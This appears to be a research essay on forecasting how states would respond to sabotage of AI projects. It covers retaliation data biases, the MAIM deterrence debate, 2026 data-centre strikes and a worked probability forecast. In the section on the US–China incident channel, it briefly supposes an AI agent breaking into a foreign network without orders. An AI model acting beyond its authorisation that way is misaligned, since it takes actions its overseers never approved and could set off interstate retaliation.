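Israeli officials later explained that Israel had stayed silent about its strike on Al Kibar to spare President Assad a humiliation that might have forced Syria to retaliate. Syria co-operated by denying that the building was a reactor. Secrecy can therefore change both how a state responds and what researchers can see of the response.

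Secrecy can have a large effect on the record alone. Suppose a state suffers 100 acts of sabotage and retaliates for 60 of them, and that half the attacks and half the replies become public, independently of each other. Researchers would know of 50 attacks, 30 of which met a reply. Only 15 of those replies would be public, so the measured response rate would be 30 per cent instead of 60. Another 15 public replies would look unprovoked because they answered attacks that stayed secret.

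Secrecy can also make retaliation look more common than it is. A government that plans to retaliate has a reason to publicise the attack first, while one that plans to do nothing may prefer to keep it secret. Suppose a government suffers 100 attacks, answers 60 of them and makes every reply public. If it reveals 80 per cent of the attacks it means to answer and 20 per cent of those it means to ignore, researchers will know of 48 answered attacks and 8 unanswered ones. They will measure a retaliation rate of 86 per cent, when the true rate is 60.

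Mistaken attribution adds a further error. If a list has the wrong attacker in a fifth of cases, a victim that always retaliates against the real attacker will appear to retaliate only 80 per cent of the time, and to attack innocent states in the rest. Kostyuk and Zhukov dealt with this by marking every unclaimed cyber attack as disputed, even when several governments and security companies had blamed the same state. This rule avoids false accusations, but for sabotage it would leave almost no cases to count, because an attacker that wants to avoid retaliation rarely claims the attack.

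A victim may also retaliate against someone other than the attacker. If Iran attacked Saudi Aramco in revenge for Stuxnet, it hit a partner of the United States rather than the United States or Israel, the two suspected culprits. Data on Iran's acts towards those two states would not include the retaliation.

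## Predicting responses to attacks on AI projects

Some strategists expect states to attack a rival's most advanced AI project, much as Israel attacked Iran's centrifuges. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state. Its rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers MAIM a possible default and describes sabotage that escalates from cyber attacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

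### What the sabotage argument assumes about retaliation

Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) concludes that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on identifying who carried out the sabotage.

That is true of what sets off the sabotage, but the saboteur still has to live with the victim's reply. In the simplest version, sabotage is worthwhile if

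pL > rC

where p is the chance that it stops the project, L is the loss the saboteur expects if the project succeeds, r is the chance that the victim retaliates, and C is what retaliation would cost. With the invented values p = 0.3, L = 100, r = 0.5 and C = 40, the saboteur compares 30 with 20 and attacks. If the victim has committed itself to massive retaliation, so that r = 0.9 and C = 60, the comparison is 30 with 54 and the saboteur holds back. MAIM therefore assumes that retaliation will be rare enough, or mild enough, to bear.

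In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. They also suggest that the United States could commit itself in advance to massive retaliation, though they admit this would be risky. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will change and states will come to see sabotage as self-defence. But this would reduce retaliation only if the victim saw it that way too. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is an awkward example because Iran did retaliate.

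Secrecy helps the saboteur by lowering r, but it conflicts with another part of Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, which is to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A rival that cannot identify the saboteur will not know whose line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

Other critics worry about mistakes. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake it for a dash to superintelligence, and order sabotage that leads to retaliation. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He would rather have both governments promise not to attack, make their AI industries harder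 to disable, and keep the ability to retaliate against anyone who attacks anyway. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

Game theory gives some support to the prediction that states will turn to sabotage, but not to the hope that this will be stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round both sides choose sabotage. Repeated play sustained cooperation in Axelrod's tournaments, but Root finds that it makes the AI race less stable. One possible reason is that a breakthrough could end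 the game. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 a round to each side, mutual sabotage 1, and sabotaging a restrained rival 4. If one act of sabotage ends all later restraint, each side will hold back only if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. A government that expects its rival to win outright before the next round will not value that round so highly, so it will choose sabotage.

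### Strikes on data centres in 2026

States did attack data centres in 2026, but during wars. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed several of the attacks in the table.

| Date (2026) | Attack | Stated or likely reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damage a third in Bahrain | The American and Israeli attack on Iran the day before | The war went on; no known reply specific to the data centres |
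| 11 March | A strike, which Iran blamed on Israel and the United States, hits the data centre of Bank Sepah in Tehran | The bank paid the salaries of Iran's armed forces | The same day, Iran threatened banks and an IRGC-linked outlet listed 29 technology sites as targets |
| April | The IRGC says it hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon site in Bahrain | Assassinations in Iran | No known specific reply |
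| 21 July | The IRGC says its cruise missiles destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain | American strikes on the site of a nuclear power plant | The United States was already bombing Iran every night |
| October | Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company | Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres | On 19 October a Russian missile destroyed a Ukrainian telecoms data centre |

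The evidence for the March attack is good. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon itself as saying that drones had "directly struck" the two Emirati sites. The evidence for the later attacks in the Gulf depends more on Iranian statements. Ynet's *Iran claims wave of strikes on US tech giants* relays the IRGC's account of the April strikes, and Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify the July claim. But the damage kept Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain offline until at least September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

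Iran's attacks were replies, and they would be hard to code in a study of directed dyads. According to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the IRGC presented its July attack on the American company's building as an answer to the US bombing of the Darkhovin nuclear site, which was under construction in Iran. A coder who recorded only states and territory would enter an unprovoked Iranian attack on Bahrain and miss that Iran was replying to the United States.

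American reactions to the damage at Amazon's data centre are just as hard to find in the record. The United States bombed Iran for ten nights in a row in July, but its military said the bombing was to protect commercial shipping. A statistical model could easily count the next night's bombing as retaliation for the data centre, when it was really a continuation of the existing campaign.

The exchange between Russia and Ukraine looks more like reciprocity in kind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's data centres. One of the sites, at Kaluga, was the largest data centre in Russia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data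 center* (2026) reports a Russian strike days later. That strike may have been a reply, but Russia had already been hitting Ukrainian data centres before the Yandex strikes.

None of these attacks closely resembles sabotage of a rival's AI project. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) says the data centres became targets because of their military use. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, agrees that Iran very probably hit the Emirati sites on purpose, but doubts that Iran knew what military work, if any, the sites did. RUSI thinks Iran wanted to frighten investors, disrupt daily life and put pressure on America's partners. A government that wanted to stop a training run would choose its target differently, and might well try to hide its involvement.

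### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to face this problem, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI at a summit in Washington in September 2026. The next exchange is set for November. They also announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and Beijing uses "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

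A channel like this would be most useful after an accident, for example if an AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders and its government wanted to explain before the other side hit back. It would help less after deliberate sabotage, because the saboteur would probably use the call to deny it. Calls would be private, so event data would show only a late reply or none. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Until they have that habit, a forecaster should probably give the channel little weight.

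### Choosing the case and the precedents

A forecaster first has to name an attacker, a target and an act, because "an attack on AI" could mean anything from a stolen file to a missile. Suppose that Chinese state hackers tamper with the cooling controls of a cluster in the United States on which an American company is training a model. A tenth of the chips burn out and training stops for six weeks, but nobody is hurt. The forecast is of the most serious publicly known act that the American government takes against China because of this, within a year of discovering the damage. The possible outcomes, from least to most serious, are:

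- No visible reply. Washington does nothing, or nothing that becomes public.
- A reply in another domain, such as sanctions, indictments or tighter export controls.
- A reply in kind, meaning a cyber attack that does similar damage to Chinese AI computing.
- A larger reply, such as destructive cyber attacks on many sites, or a military strike.

The next step is to find the class of past cases most similar to the cluster attack. Each obvious candidate matches it in one respect and differs in others.

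| Past cases | What matches | What differs | How often a reply followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations between rival states, 2000–2016 | The method | Many were espionage | 33%, counting cyber replies only |
| Seven well-known attacks on weapons programmes since 1981 | The aim | Five were against Iran, and most were bombings | 43%, counting open military replies only |
| Strikes on data centres in 2026 | The type of target | All took place during wars | Impossible to separate from the fighting |
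| US–China tariffs and export controls | The two states | Open acts under domestic law | Usually, and within days |

A forecaster could therefore start with a one in three chance of a reply or with near certainty, depending on the reference class and on what counts as a reply. The closest matches are probably the few damaging covert or cyber operations whose victims had a suspect, such as the 2021 explosion at Natanz and Iran's 2022 attack on Albania. There are too few of these to give a usable rate, so a forecaster has to judge the starting probability and use the table to check that it isn't wildly off.

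### A worked forecast

All the numbers below are illustrative. The starting chances are for responses to a damaging cyber attack by a known attacker. The forecaster multiplies them by an adjustment for each feature of the case, then rescales the results to add up to 100. In this example, the results already add up to 100 before rescaling.

| | No visible reply | Another domain | In kind | Larger |
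|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance (%) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Inertia | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Tolerance threshold | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Third parties | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.75 |
| Attacker known (%) | 20 | 45 | 20 | 15 |
| Attacker unknown (%) | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Inertia makes sanctions and export controls more likely, because Washington has used them against rivals before and could extend them quickly. Burnt-out chips are more serious than the espionage that governments usually tolerate, so the tolerance threshold makes silence less likely and a larger reply more likely. The adjustment for third parties assumes that allies who depend on Chinese minerals would press Washington not to escalate. Allies might also impose their own sanctions, which would need a separate forecast.

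The last row covers an attack that Washington cannot attribute to anyone. Washington might still act on suspicion, for instance by tightening export controls without citing the sabotage.

If there is a 95 per cent chance that Washington identifies China, the chance of no visible reply is (0.95 × 20) + (0.05 × 80) = 23 per cent. The same calculation for each outcome gives:

| Chance that Washington identifies China | No visible reply | Another domain | In kind | Larger |
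|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| 60% | 44% | 33% | 14% | 9% |

Weaker attribution nearly doubles the chance of silence and cuts the chance of a larger reply by more than a third.

This treats 60 per cent as the chance that investigators will eventually be sure. It could instead mean that they will still be only 60 per cent sure when they finish. Suppose officials value punishing the right state at 1 and punishing the wrong one at −3. If the probability that they have identified the right state is p, the expected value of a serious reply is p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. It is +0.8 at 95 per cent and −0.6 at 60 per cent. Officials who reasoned this way would hardly ever choose a reply in kind or a larger one at 60 per cent, so the chances of 14 and 9 per cent in the table would be much too high. The survey evidence also supports lower chances,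 since Americans' support for retaliation falls as attribution becomes less certain. The forecast therefore depends on whether the investigators are likely to end up sure or still in doubt.

The starting chances matter almost as much as attribution. Raising the starting chance of silence from 40 to 60 per cent, and shrinking the other three chances in proportion, raises the final chance of silence from 23 to 38 per cent with 95 per cent attribution. Two careful people who chose different precedents could easily disagree by that much.

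Selection matters here, as it did in past crises. If Chinese leaders approve the operation only when they expect a mild reply, the table will overstate how harshly Washington responds.

### Do the old patterns apply to AI?

The main argument for using past behaviour to predict responses is that an attack on a training cluster would go to many of the same offices that handled earlier hacks. The Treasury would propose sanctions, the Commerce Department export controls, and Cyber Command targets. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point about attackers, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. The rivalry between the United States and China also predates AI, and inertia is among the most consistent findings in the event-data studies.

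The stakes could be much higher than in most past cases. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to their existence. American leaders who believed this might treat six lost weeks as the loss of a decisive lead and reply far more harshly than they did to any earlier hack. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment when one side gains control. In that case a six-week delay would be expensive but not decisive, and past tolerance would be a better guide. The forecast therefore depends partly on how AI will develop, which data on past conflicts cannot settle, and partly on which view leaders hold at the time, whether or not they are right.

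Another difference is that governments ran the reactors and centrifuges in the earlier cases, while private companies own most of the leading American clusters. A company may prefer to call sabotage an equipment failure, and its government may see the damage as a commercial loss. Companies can also move work elsewhere, as Amazon did when it helped customers leave its Bahrain servers after drone attacks in March, which reduces the pressure to retaliate. But *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies as an attack on the country, and to meet the first test of that policy with "decisive force". Adopting this policy should make a larger reply more likely. CSIS would leave the list of protected companies vague, however, so an attacker could not be sure where the threshold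 was.

Some of the most important reactions would not be directed at China. Washington might move the project underground, spread it over many sites or spend more to make up the lost time. All of these would count as "no visible reply" in the worked forecast, as would a secret programme like the one Iraq began after the Osirak raid. Predicting whether sabotage would slow a rival down therefore requires a separate forecast of these reactions.

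There is also no public series of peacetime attacks on training clusters to test these numbers against. One may emerge, since O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to attack data centres in conflicts short of war as well. Until then, forecasters can practise on smaller and more frequent events, such as the theft of an AI company's models or a new round of chip controls. They could publish their probabilities beforehand and check whether they do better than someone who assumes that each government will do what it did last time.
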